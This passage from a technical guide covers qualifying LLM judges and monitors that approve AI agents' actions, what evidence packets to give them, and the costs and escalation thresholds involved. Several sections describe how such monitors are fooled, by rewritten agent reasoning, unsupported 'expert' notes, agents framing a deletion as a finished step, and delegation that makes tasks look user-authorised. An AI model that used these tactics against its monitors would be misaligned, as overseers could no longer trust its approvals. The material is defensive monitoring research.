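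It also helps to test the evaluator on some of the agent's own past mistakes. An evaluator may catch every planted error and still accept the errors the agent actually makes, especially if both use the same or similar models.

#### Length

A monitor that works on short records can fail on long ones. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested seven models as safety monitors on simulated agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. The monitors had to follow a given rule to compare two runs of the same session and decide whether a value stated in the middle had changed.

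Average accuracy fell steadily as the sessions got longer, but no individual model followed that pattern. Five models stayed about the same or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points, falling from near-perfect accuracy on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. Nobody could have predicted the drop from their short-session scores.

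These models are fairly old, and a current one may well handle 64 turns. But the result shows why a team can't infer an evaluator's reliability on long packets from its score on short ones or from other models' results. A simple test is to take cases the evaluator gets right and add realistic material until the packet is as long as the longest it will receive.

#### Details that shouldn't matter

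Dev and colleagues tested four judges on answers whose layout had been changed with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation. They also tested paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, and exact repeats. On two of the three benchmarks that included layout changes, judges did worst on some of those changes. Changes in wording typically affected them less. No judge was reliable on every benchmark, and Llama 4 Maverick, one of the cheapest, was often the most reliable.

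When an evaluator chooses between two options, the order of the options should vary too. Yang and colleagues found that even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

#### Two kinds of error

A single accuracy figure can make very different evaluators look the same. Dev and colleagues gave each judge 16 agent records with a planted violation and 16 that the tool had edited to satisfy the rules. Two of the judges had identical overall accuracy:

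| Judge | Misses | False refusals | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 81% |

For an irreversible action, the second pattern is usually better, because a false refusal causes some delay while a miss may cause permanent damage. For a low-stakes check that runs thousands of times a day, the first may be better. With so few cases, though, the two judges may not actually differ.

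### How many cases are enough

A measured error rate is an estimate, and with few cases it can be far from the truth. In a test described earlier, Claude Code's auto mode missed 9 of 52 real dangerous actions, which is 17%. To see how uncertain that is, we can calculate a 95% interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One standard method is the Wilson interval, which Yang and colleagues also use:

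(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Ten times as many cases with the same measured rate (90 misses in 520) would narrow the interval to between 14% and 21%, about a third of its original width.

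The same calculation gives an interval from 14% to 56% for five misses in 16 cases, and from 3% to 36% for two. The intervals from such a small sample overlap so much that Claude Opus 4.5's higher miss count in the RAND test could easily be due to chance.

A perfect score also leaves room for error. Suppose an evaluator catches all of 100 bad actions. If its true miss rate were 3%, it would still have a 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8% chance of getting through the test without a miss. The test therefore can't rule out a miss rate near 3% at the usual 95% level. More generally, after zero misses in *n* cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*:

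| Bad cases, all caught | Miss rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A team should compare the upper end of the interval, not the measured rate, with the limit it set in advance. If the limit were 20%, auto mode's measured 17% would be below it, but the test wouldn't show that the system meets the limit, because the true rate might be 30%.

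For rare and severe actions, a team will seldom have 300 real examples. It can add planted ones, but the test may still not show that the evaluator is safe enough. In that case, a person should make the decision, or a fixed rule should block the action.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. A hundred paraphrases of one bad deletion mostly test whether the evaluator recognises that deletion, so they give much less information than a hundred different deletions. Song correctly averaged the repeated reviews of each piece and based the statistical tests on the 30 pieces rather than the 90 reviews.

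To compare two evaluators, a team should give both the same cases and look at those where only one is right. This is more sensitive than comparing separate error rates because it removes the effect of some cases being harder than others. The team can also use the results to see how often both fail on the same case, which it needs to know before pairing them.

### When the model or prompt changes

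Testing an evaluator qualifies only the version tested. An upgrade may not judge better, even though newer models are usually more capable overall. Yang and colleagues compared successive models on four sets of judging tasks. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up clearly improved judging on two of the sets. None of the later Qwen3 steps or the successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 made a reliable difference.

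A new version can also change how it judges in ways that average accuracy hides. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each of which needs a different response:

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores move up or down but mostly keep their order | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Adjust the threshold using known cases |
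| The order of the cases changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Score the cases again, or keep the old version |
| The scores no longer separate good from bad | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new version |

The new Mistral version still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and when the researchers asked it to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Only its scores had stopped being useful, so someone who checked a few of its written explanations would probably have concluded that it was working well.

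This failure also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the new version's spread of scores but made no difference to the previous version. On a set of code reviews, the new version could still separate good from bad. So there is reason to retest an evaluator when its instructions are edited, even if the edit looks harmless, or when it is used for a new kind of decision.

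Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 model calls on known cases before a new version goes into use. The check looks first for collapsed scores, then for changes in their order, and finally for a simple shift. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their results, so the thresholds are a starting point rather than an established standard.

They then tried the check on the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, using 48 known proposals. The new version was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and 12.5% of the proposals crossed the acceptance threshold. The check correctly showed that the scores needed adjusting, but its estimate of the change was too low. On a larger set of proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions gave different acceptance decisions in 33% of cases. Adjusting the scores with the 48 known cases reduced that to 19%, which would still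 be far too high for a high-stakes evaluator.

A small check like this can therefore help reject a bad version quickly, but it can't replace full qualification. For high-stakes decisions, the old version should stay in use until the new one has passed the same tests, including the rare cases and the longest packets. If the provider withdraws the old version before then, those decisions should go to another qualified evaluator or a person in the meantime.

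Companies can also change a hosted model without changing its name, and even a dated version doesn't guarantee the same weights, so it makes sense to run a small set of known cases on a schedule and after announced updates. Those cases should stay out of the evaluator's prompt and any training data the team controls, so that a good result reflects judgment rather than memory.

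## What to show the fresh evaluator

A fresh evaluator never sees the working context, so it avoids that context's bias but may also lack a fact it needs, such as the user's instruction to wait for approval. The handoff packet has to supply such facts without reintroducing the bias.

### Informed and uninformed judges

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026) measured how much the missing facts matter. The researchers gave the same judge the same text to check, with the material that the text had to respect (the informed judge) and without it (the uninformed judge).

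In one case, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information. Without seeing the passages, the judge checked this careful-sounding answer three times and found nothing wrong. When given the passages, it flagged the answer because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

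The clearest comparison used 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items that a judge flags and the share of good items that it accepts:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false refusal rate) / 2.

Guessing scores 0.5, as does flagging everything, which avoids all misses but refuses every good item. The worst of the three judges scored 0.775 with the document, while the best scored only 0.587 without it. Without the document, the three judges scored within 0.022 of one another, even though the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

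Giving a judge the source document doesn't help much if the judge can't use it. When judges checked summaries of long documents, having the source raised their balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Putting the whole working record into the packet is therefore not a safe way to make sure nothing is missing.

An uninformed judge does more harm when a system acts on its advice. The researchers tested this on 1,080 responses to requests with constraints that a program could check, such as length and format. A judge that saw only the response reported what was wrong with it, and the model that wrote the response then revised it. The share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%. It rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without a report, and to 88% with an informed judge's report. With the uninformed reports, the model fixed about as many unmet constraints as it did with no report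 (90 against 98), but it broke 331 that it had previously met, compared with 56 with no report.

That judge hadn't seen the request, which is an unusually severe handicap. In a more realistic follow-up on 300 responses, the judge saw what the user wanted but not the constraints, as if they were in separate standing instructions. Acting on the judge's reports still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result. A fresh evaluator is in a similar position if it knows that a user wants a tidy inbox but not that the user wants to approve deletions.

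This matters for approval decisions because Claude Code and Codex both tell the agent why they blocked an action, and the agent then looks for another way to do the job. If the evaluator's reason is wrong, the agent could abandon a sound plan for a worse one.

### How much material, and in what form

Extra material can undo the benefit of the right material. In another of the experiments, a judge checked 632 sentences from news summaries, and the researchers varied whether it saw the original article, a correct summary written by a person, or both:

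| Judge saw the sentences and | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.565 | 80% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The correct summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article and the correct summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The judge probably treated the correct summary as a model answer and flagged true sentences that the summary didn't cover. A reference answer did help on questions with only one right answer. Most approval decisions are more like the summaries, since legitimate requests can look very different. Including an example of a properly approved action in the packet may therefore do more harm than good.

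The wrong source also causes false alarms. When the judge received the source for a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per correct answer, up from 12.4 with no source. It also found more of the real errors, but only because it flagged more overall.

The judge found almost as many errors when it saw only a small part of the right source. On 166 answers, it saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which came to 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer.

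Recall alone overstates this result. When the researchers removed the nearest sentences and kept the other 89% of the source, the judge still found 87% of the errors, but its false alarms nearly tripled. That increase is better evidence that the judge needed those sentences in particular.

Selecting by relevance works well for logs and documentation, but it is risky for a user's instructions. A prohibition may share no words with the command it forbids, so a relevance search could easily miss it. Users' messages are usually short compared with tool results, so the packet should normally include all of them that bear on the task, along with every pinned rule.

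Three other changes affected how well the judge used its material:

- **Requiring a citation for each complaint**, with numbered source sentences, cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer and lowered recall by only half a point.
- **Listing the requirements explicitly** removed more false alarms than any other change to the judge's input.
- **Having the judge restate the source first** lowered balanced accuracy on long documents from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

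A packet should therefore list the rules one by one and quote the evidence, without summarising it.

The researchers wrote down 83 predictions before the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction and 32 met the standard set in advance. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, including the one for the 11% test, which required no increase in false alarms. The main contrast between informed and uninformed judges held. The predictions were in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when the researchers made them.

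The experiments covered answers, summaries, translations and arithmetic, not decisions about whether to allow a command to run. The tests of how much source to show used one judge and one dataset. It seems safe to conclude that an evaluator needs the right source, but not that 11% of a source will be enough for another task.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

A system could give the evaluator tools to look for the facts itself instead of relying on a packet. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this protects a judge from a misleading hint. Their judges could read the full record of an agent's work, run code, query databases and search the web, depending on the task. Separate checks had established whether each piece of work succeeded.

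Each judge first assessed the work three times without a hint, and the majority verdict counted. It then did so three more times with a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note contained no evidence. These are the results across about 980 cases per judge:

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
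|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% |

The note overturned 31% of correct verdicts on average across all combinations of judge and dataset. The worst case was Qwen on database tasks, where the note overturned 36 of 47. A much weaker note, in which the writer admitted to only skimming the work, still overturned 11% on average.

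The most accurate judge was also the most easily misled, so a good score on clean cases doesn't show that an evaluator can resist a hint. Sonnet's low figure may make it look slightly better than it is, because Sonnet produced the work in two of the five datasets.

One task was to move 200 customer records into a database. With and without the note, the judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 had arrived. It passed the work with 99% confidence when there was no note but failed it when there was one, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

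Brown and colleagues had other models compare the judges' records to find out why the verdicts changed. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The two open models more often stopped looking too early or invented a reason for the new verdict.

More investigation didn't reliably help. The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps, although harder cases may have needed more steps. On four of the five datasets, judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work. The exception was software repair, where a note falsely claiming success led judges to overturn 36% of their correct failing verdicts. That is worrying when an evaluator reads an agent's claim that its change is ready to deploy.

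The note's wording, source and position also mattered. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which of seven or nine types of error appeared in a piece of failed work. When told in a note that the errors were present, it marked 46% to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked, but only 22% to 24% when asked to check for them. Notes from a supposed expert had about twice the effect of notes from another AI judge. The effect was strongest when the note was in the judge's own instructions.

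When a warning told Sonnet not to trust earlier reviews, the note overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%, but also corrected only 12% of its wrong ones, down from 30%. The researchers knew what kind of note they were defending against, so the warning might work less well in practice. Requiring evidence for each criterion barely helped, as the note still overturned 16% of correct verdicts.

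Removing the verdict is safer than warning about it, as with the random earlier scores that anchored judges in other experiments. But some hints are right, and about a third of the corrections in this study came from a check that the judge had previously skipped. A packet can keep much of that benefit by replacing the verdict with a question. If an earlier reviewer wrote that a backup was incomplete, the packet can include the question "Is the backup complete?" and the backup system's own record.

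### Evidence and arguments

Auto mode's design seems to contradict the finding that judges need more information. In Anthropic's tests, a version of the classifier that also saw the agent's messages and tool results was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic attributes this to a shorter record being easier to read and leaving less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision.

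The results are compatible once we separate evidence from arguments. Evidence is something the evaluator can compare with the action, such as the user's request, a rule or the current contents of a database. An argument is a claim about what the evaluator should conclude, such as "The user approved this earlier." The user's actual message is evidence, and it may show that the user approved a different action.

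Auto mode removed the agent's arguments but kept the user's messages, which are the most important evidence about permission. Anthropic also tried removing those messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it had too little information to be useful and blocked things users had plainly requested.

Arguments can mislead a judge even when it has all the evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions and observations unchanged increased wrong approvals by up to 90%.

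It is harder to decide whether to show the evaluator tool results, because they contain evidence but can also contain an attacker's instructions. Removing them protects the classifier from those instructions but also hides the evidence. For example, if a user asks to cancel a job and the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic removed the agent's messages and the tool results together, so its test doesn't show how much each removal contributed to the improvement.

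OpenAI lets Codex's reviewer see tool results, and the two companies' published error rates don't show which choice is better.

A packet can avoid most of this tradeoff if a program looks up the needed facts itself. The program could query the cluster for the owner of job "abc123" and pass on only the owner's name, with none of the text the agent had read. CAPER's short reports of a command's effects, which greatly reduced harm, work similarly.

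### A packet for deleting a production database

Suppose a company is moving its orders from a database called `orders_v1` to a new one called `orders_v2`, and an agent proposes to delete the old one. The packet could look like this:

| Part | Contents | Where the program gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | `DROP DATABASE orders_v1;` on the production server | The blocked command |
| Current state | `orders_v1` received 38 orders in the last hour, and none of them is in `orders_v2` | Read-only queries on both databases, just before the review |
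| User's own words | Monday: "Once everything has moved over, delete the old orders database." Tuesday: "Keep the 2023 invoices until finance has exported them." | The message log, with sender and time |
| Applicable rules | The owner of a production database must approve its deletion. A search of the approval log found no approval for `orders_v1`. | The company's policy and approval log |
| Recovery options | The last backup finished 26 hours ago. The log shows no test of restoring it. | The backup system |

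Every packet ends with the same neutral instruction to cite, for each condition on the action, the line that shows it is met, or to say that no line does.

An evaluator with this packet should not approve the deletion. Orders are still arriving in the old database, the owner hasn't approved deleting it, and nothing shows that finance has exported the invoices. Restoring the backup might not work, and even if it did, more than a day of orders would be lost.

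The packet leaves out the agent's justification, which might be "The migration is finished and nothing uses the old database any more." It also leaves out earlier verdicts, including any from the agent or a first-stage filter. But the justification contains a factual claim worth checking, so the program checks whether anything still writes to `orders_v1`. In this example something does, and the packet includes that result.

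Approval needs particular care because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who allowed it and when. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 invented scenarios. Each scenario had four versions that differed only in the evidence of permission. Two versions allowed the operation and two didn't. For example, an employee could issue a refund while a manager's delegation was active but not after the manager had withdrawn it.

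Two of the eight systems tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly, so an evaluator can judge such cases well when it has the evidence. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because a refund isn't harmful in itself.

Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one of 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules. It let a user view a folder because that user owned a document inside it. The equivalent error here would be to accept permission to delete one table as permission to delete the whole database. The packet should therefore show who gave each approval, exactly what it covers and whether it is still in force. Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer removed the one wrong approval but also blocked 171 legitimate requests.

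The person who makes the final decision on an irreversible deletion can use the same packet. The automatic check is still useful because it can stop a request like this one before anyone spends time reviewing it.

### Who writes the packet

Letting the agent write the packet is risky, even though it knows the task. If compaction has removed Tuesday's message about the invoices from the agent's context, the agent will leave it out of the packet, and the fresh evaluator will have no sign that anything is missing.

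An agent that still has all the facts can also mislead the evaluator. It may describe the deletion as the last step of a finished migration, which presents the conclusion as a fact. Or it may check the wrong server and report the result in good faith.

The agent's words become more dangerous when they appear as a user's message. When one agent delegates work to another in Claude Code, the second agent receives the instruction in that form, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the instruction is still recognisable as that agent's own choice. *Ajar* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. It found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction to make it was in the user's message, which is reasonable only if the user wrote the instruction.

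A program should fill in a fixed template for the evaluator's packet, copying the user's messages from the log and reading the current state from the system. The agent can suggest other records for the program to fetch, such as a ticket in which the owner approved a deletion. The agent should not be able to remove anything, reword a message or write in the user's part of the packet.

This is easy for the command and the state of the database, but harder for the rules and messages, because someone has to decide which ones apply. The team can decide this in advance for its most dangerous actions. For deleting a database, the template might always require the owner's approval, recent writes, the latest backup and every user message that mentions the data or sets a limit. If a model has to pick out those messages, it should read the original log in a fresh context and include any messages it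 is unsure about.

### When evidence is missing

Before it calls the evaluator, the program should check that the packet has every required part. It also has to distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that failed. "No approval in the log" is evidence against the deletion, but "The approval log did not respond" is not evidence either way. An empty field could mean either, and an evaluator might ignore it.

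Besides approving or refusing, the evaluator needs to be able to say that it can't tell and name the fact it is missing. The program can then fetch that fact, build a new packet and ask again in a new session. According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer rarely looks things up for itself, so a system shouldn't count on the evaluator to notice what it lacks. If the program can't find the fact, the action stays blocked and the question goes to someone who can answer it. In this example, finance would answer questions about the invoices and the owner would answer questions about the approval.

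A review that fails should also block the action, but it shouldn't count as a refusal. Jing and colleagues show how misleading it can be to mix the two. When they asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a detailed report on each request, none of the 80 forbidden operations went ahead, but the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The program had blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the model's replies. The same problem blocked most of the 80 legitimate operations, and only 10 went ahead. When the researchers forced the replies into a fixed format, 71 of the legitimate operations went ahead and still none of the forbidden ones did.

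The agent should also receive the actual reason its action wasn't approved. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. After a refusal, the agent should look for a safer plan or ask the user. If the review itself failed, the program should repeat it. An agent that mistakes a timeout for a refusal might drop a good plan and try something riskier.

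## Comparing the routes on cost and delay

A fresh review with a good packet may prevent an expensive mistake, but it costs money and delays the work. A team can compare the routes by adding the cost of using each to the losses from the errors it misses.

The model uses tokens to read and write. Changing route can also waste a cached context, and the agent or its user may have to wait. People spend time on reviews, and a false refusal blocks work that should have gone ahead.

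### Tokens and lost caches

Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for those it writes (output). Because an agent sends its whole context with every request, providers also offer prompt caching. They store the processed start of the context and charge much less when the next request begins with the same text. These were the standard prices per million tokens in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and the price list from OpenAI:

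| Model | Input | Writing to the cache | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

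The cache prices are for the shortest storage time, which is 5 minutes for Claude and 30 minutes for OpenAI's models. Each use of a Claude cache restarts the 5 minutes at no extra charge.

A cache works only if the new request matches the old one exactly from the beginning. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that any change forces the provider to reprocess everything after it. Each model also has its own cache, so switching models mid-session means paying full price for the entire history.

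Consider one decision by an Opus 5.5 agent with 200,000 tokens of context. Suppose that a verdict takes 2,000 output tokens, a summary takes 5,000, a refreshed context holds 20,000 tokens and a handoff packet holds 10,000. These sizes are invented, but the prices are real:

| Route | What the system pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, cache intact | Reading 200,000 cached tokens, verdict | $0.08 |
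| Continue, cache expired | Writing 200,000 tokens to the cache again, verdict | $1.04 |
| Refresh from a summary, cache intact | Reading 200,000 cached tokens, summary, caching the new context, verdict | $0.28 |
| Refresh from a summary, cache expired | The same, with 200,000 tokens at the full input price | $1.04 |
| Refresh from saved records, no summary | Caching the new context, verdict | $0.14 |
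| Fresh Opus 5.5 with a packet | Reading 10,000 tokens, verdict | $0.08 |
| Fresh GPT-6 Astra with a packet | Reading 10,000 tokens, verdict | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra with the full history | Reading 200,000 tokens, verdict | $2.10 |

A fresh review by the same model, working from a short packet, costs about as much as continuing with the cache intact. Using the more expensive GPT-6 Astra for that review costs 12 cents more. Giving GPT-6 Astra the full history costs about ten times as much as giving it the packet, and also passes on whatever was biasing the agent.

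The best time to refresh is often after a long pause. Once the cache has expired, continuing costs $1.04 and rebuilding the context from records costs $0.14. If the cache is still intact, refreshing from a summary costs $0.20 more than continuing, but each later step reads 180,000 fewer cached tokens and saves about $0.036, so the system recovers the extra cost after six steps.

Token prices don't include the cost of building and qualifying the evaluator. If a qualification test costs $5,000 (again invented) and the evaluator then makes 10,000 decisions before the next model change, the test adds $0.50 to each decision, more than the tokens cost.

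A thorough review costs far more than a single verdict. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents each look for a different kind of problem in a proposed code change, and a further step then checks their findings. A review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. That price and delay may be reasonable for a large change to important software, but hardly for a single command.

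Reviews that can wait can be sent in batches for later processing, which costs half the standard price according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Batching suits the spot checks in which a fresh evaluator repeats a sample of routine decisions, because no work is held up until the results arrive.

### Waiting time

Reading a long context takes time, though caching shortens the wait. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reports that a model took 11.5 seconds to begin answering a 100,000-token prompt without a cache and 2.4 seconds with one. For a 10,000-token prompt, it took 1.6 seconds without a cache and 1.1 seconds with one. An evaluator with a new 10,000-token packet could therefore start answering sooner than one with a cached context ten times as long. Current models will have different speeds, but a short packet probably still has this advantage.

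Ordinary compaction causes longer delays because the agent has to wait for it to finish. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Slipstream, ordinary compaction took up 26% to 44% of the total running time.

**A cheap first filter** reduces the average wait by sending only suspicious actions to a slow evaluator. If the filter takes *t*₁ seconds, the careful review takes *t*₂ and the filter flags a share *f* of actions, then

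average wait = *t*₁ + *f* × *t*₂.

If the filter takes 1 second and the review takes 15, harmless actions wait an average of 2.3 seconds instead of 15, because auto mode's first stage flags only 8.5% of them. The second stage is also cheaper than it looks, because its input is almost the same as the first stage's and Anthropic can take nearly all of it from the cache. But the review can't catch what the filter misses, so the most serious actions should go straight to the review.

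**Parallel review** lets the agent keep working while an evaluator checks its work. OpenAI's software for building agents checks user input this way by default, but OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tokens or called tools by the time a check fails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises making the agent wait for the check when starting it would be too costly or risky.

A system can also delay only the risky action. While a fresh evaluator considers a bulk deletion, an email agent can keep reading and sorting other messages. If the evaluator rejects the deletion, some of that work may be wasted, but nothing irreversible has happened. Two evaluators can work at the same time, so reviews of 20 and 30 seconds delay the action by 30 seconds instead of 50.

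**Background preparation** does some of the work before the decision. For example, a program can fetch the owner's approval and the backup records as soon as an agent starts planning a database migration. Just before the review, it then needs to fetch only the facts that change quickly, such as recent writes. Slipstream applies the same idea to summaries. Claude Code's local code review runs in the background with its own context while the user keeps working.

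Some providers also charge more for faster responses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, fast mode makes that model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. This would raise the cost of reviewing the 10,000-token packet from $0.16 to $0.32, which is a small price if a person is waiting.

### People's time and false refusals

A person is usually the slowest and most expensive evaluator. Five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour costs $5, or 25 times as much as the GPT-6 Astra review. The wait can be much longer than the five minutes of work if the person is asleep or in a meeting.

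A slow reply also costs money, because Claude's cache normally lasts 5 minutes from the start of the last request. If the user takes ten minutes to approve an action, the agent's next step costs $1.04 instead of $0.08. A one-hour cache avoids this, but writing 200,000 tokens to it costs $0.60 more than writing them to the 5-minute cache. Since a single expiry near the end of the session adds $0.96, the longer cache is worth buying for a session that is likely to pause for approval.

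Automatic review saves people a lot of time. In the OpenAI example from Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review cut 720 prompts to three. If each prompt takes someone 30 seconds, the total falls from six hours to 90 seconds. Fewer prompts should also reduce approval fatigue.

Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase, because the most active developers may also be the most likely to adopt it.

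The loss from a false refusal depends on what happens next. In auto mode it is usually one retry. But if nobody is available to answer questions, Claude Code ends the process after repeated denials, which could waste a whole night's work. A team should therefore estimate this loss separately for supervised and unattended jobs.

### The escalation threshold

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived a simple rule for when an agent should hand a decision to a person. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *c*_w the cost of a wrong action and *c*_ℓ the cost of the person's time. A correct action costs nothing, so the expected costs are

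acting: (1 − *p*) × *c*_w

escalating: *c*_ℓ

Escalating is cheaper when *c*_ℓ < (1 − *p*) × *c*_w. Dividing by *c*_w and rearranging gives the rule: escalate if

*p* < 1 − *c*_ℓ / *c*_w.

If a person's review costs $5 and a mistake costs $20, the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 75%. If a mistake costs $500, it is 99%. An agent that is 95% likely to be right should act in the first case and escalate in the second. The rule has the same form as Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain inputs.

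The threshold minimises cost only if the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also considered an agent whose estimate is always too high by μ. It acts whenever *p* + μ reaches the threshold, so in effect its threshold is too low by μ. They proved that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

The first few points of bias do little harm, because both choices cost almost the same near the threshold. If all values of *p* are equally common, the extra cost per decision is *c*_w × μ²/2, so doubling the bias quadruples the cost. If a mistake costs $100, 10 points of overconfidence add $0.50 per decision and 20 points add $2.

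The rule assumes that the person is always right. That was true by definition in the study, where the correct answer was whatever people had actually decided, but a fresh evaluator has its own error rate *e*. If its review costs *c* and a mistake causes a loss *L*, escalating costs *c* + *eL*, and the rule becomes

*p* < 1 − *e* − *c*/*L*.

If a review costs $2, the evaluator is wrong 3% of the time and a wrong decision loses $100, the review is worth buying only when the original AI is less than 95% likely to be right. A larger loss raises this threshold, but never to 97%. An evaluator that is wrong 3% of the time can't improve on an AI that is already right 98% of the time on the same cases.

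### How well models follow the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether eight models escalate in line with such a threshold. The four main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic and which of two films a user would prefer. They gave the model a statistic showing how predictable the case was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved.

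By varying the statistic, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time. That is its implicit threshold. The threshold formula then gives the relative costs for which such a threshold would be right, shown in the last column:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error compared with escalating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
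| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No ratio is high enough |

A threshold above 100% means the researchers estimate that the model would escalate more than half the time even if it was certain to be right. The estimates come from straight lines fitted to uneven data, so small differences between models mean little. But the range is wide enough that swapping models could greatly change how often a system asks for help.

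The researchers then removed the statistic to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model now escalated as often as it had when told that it would be right 90% of the time, they recorded its self-estimate as 90%. The self-estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

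Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. A team that checked only the average would have concluded that the model's self-estimates were reliable.

Confidence also didn't predict caution. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model on average but still escalated most of the time, while GPT-5-mini was more often underconfident but readily acted. A team therefore has to measure both confidence and caution.

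#### Prompting and training

The researchers next told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also tried giving the models more room to reason. These are the shares of correct choices between acting and escalating:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
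| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

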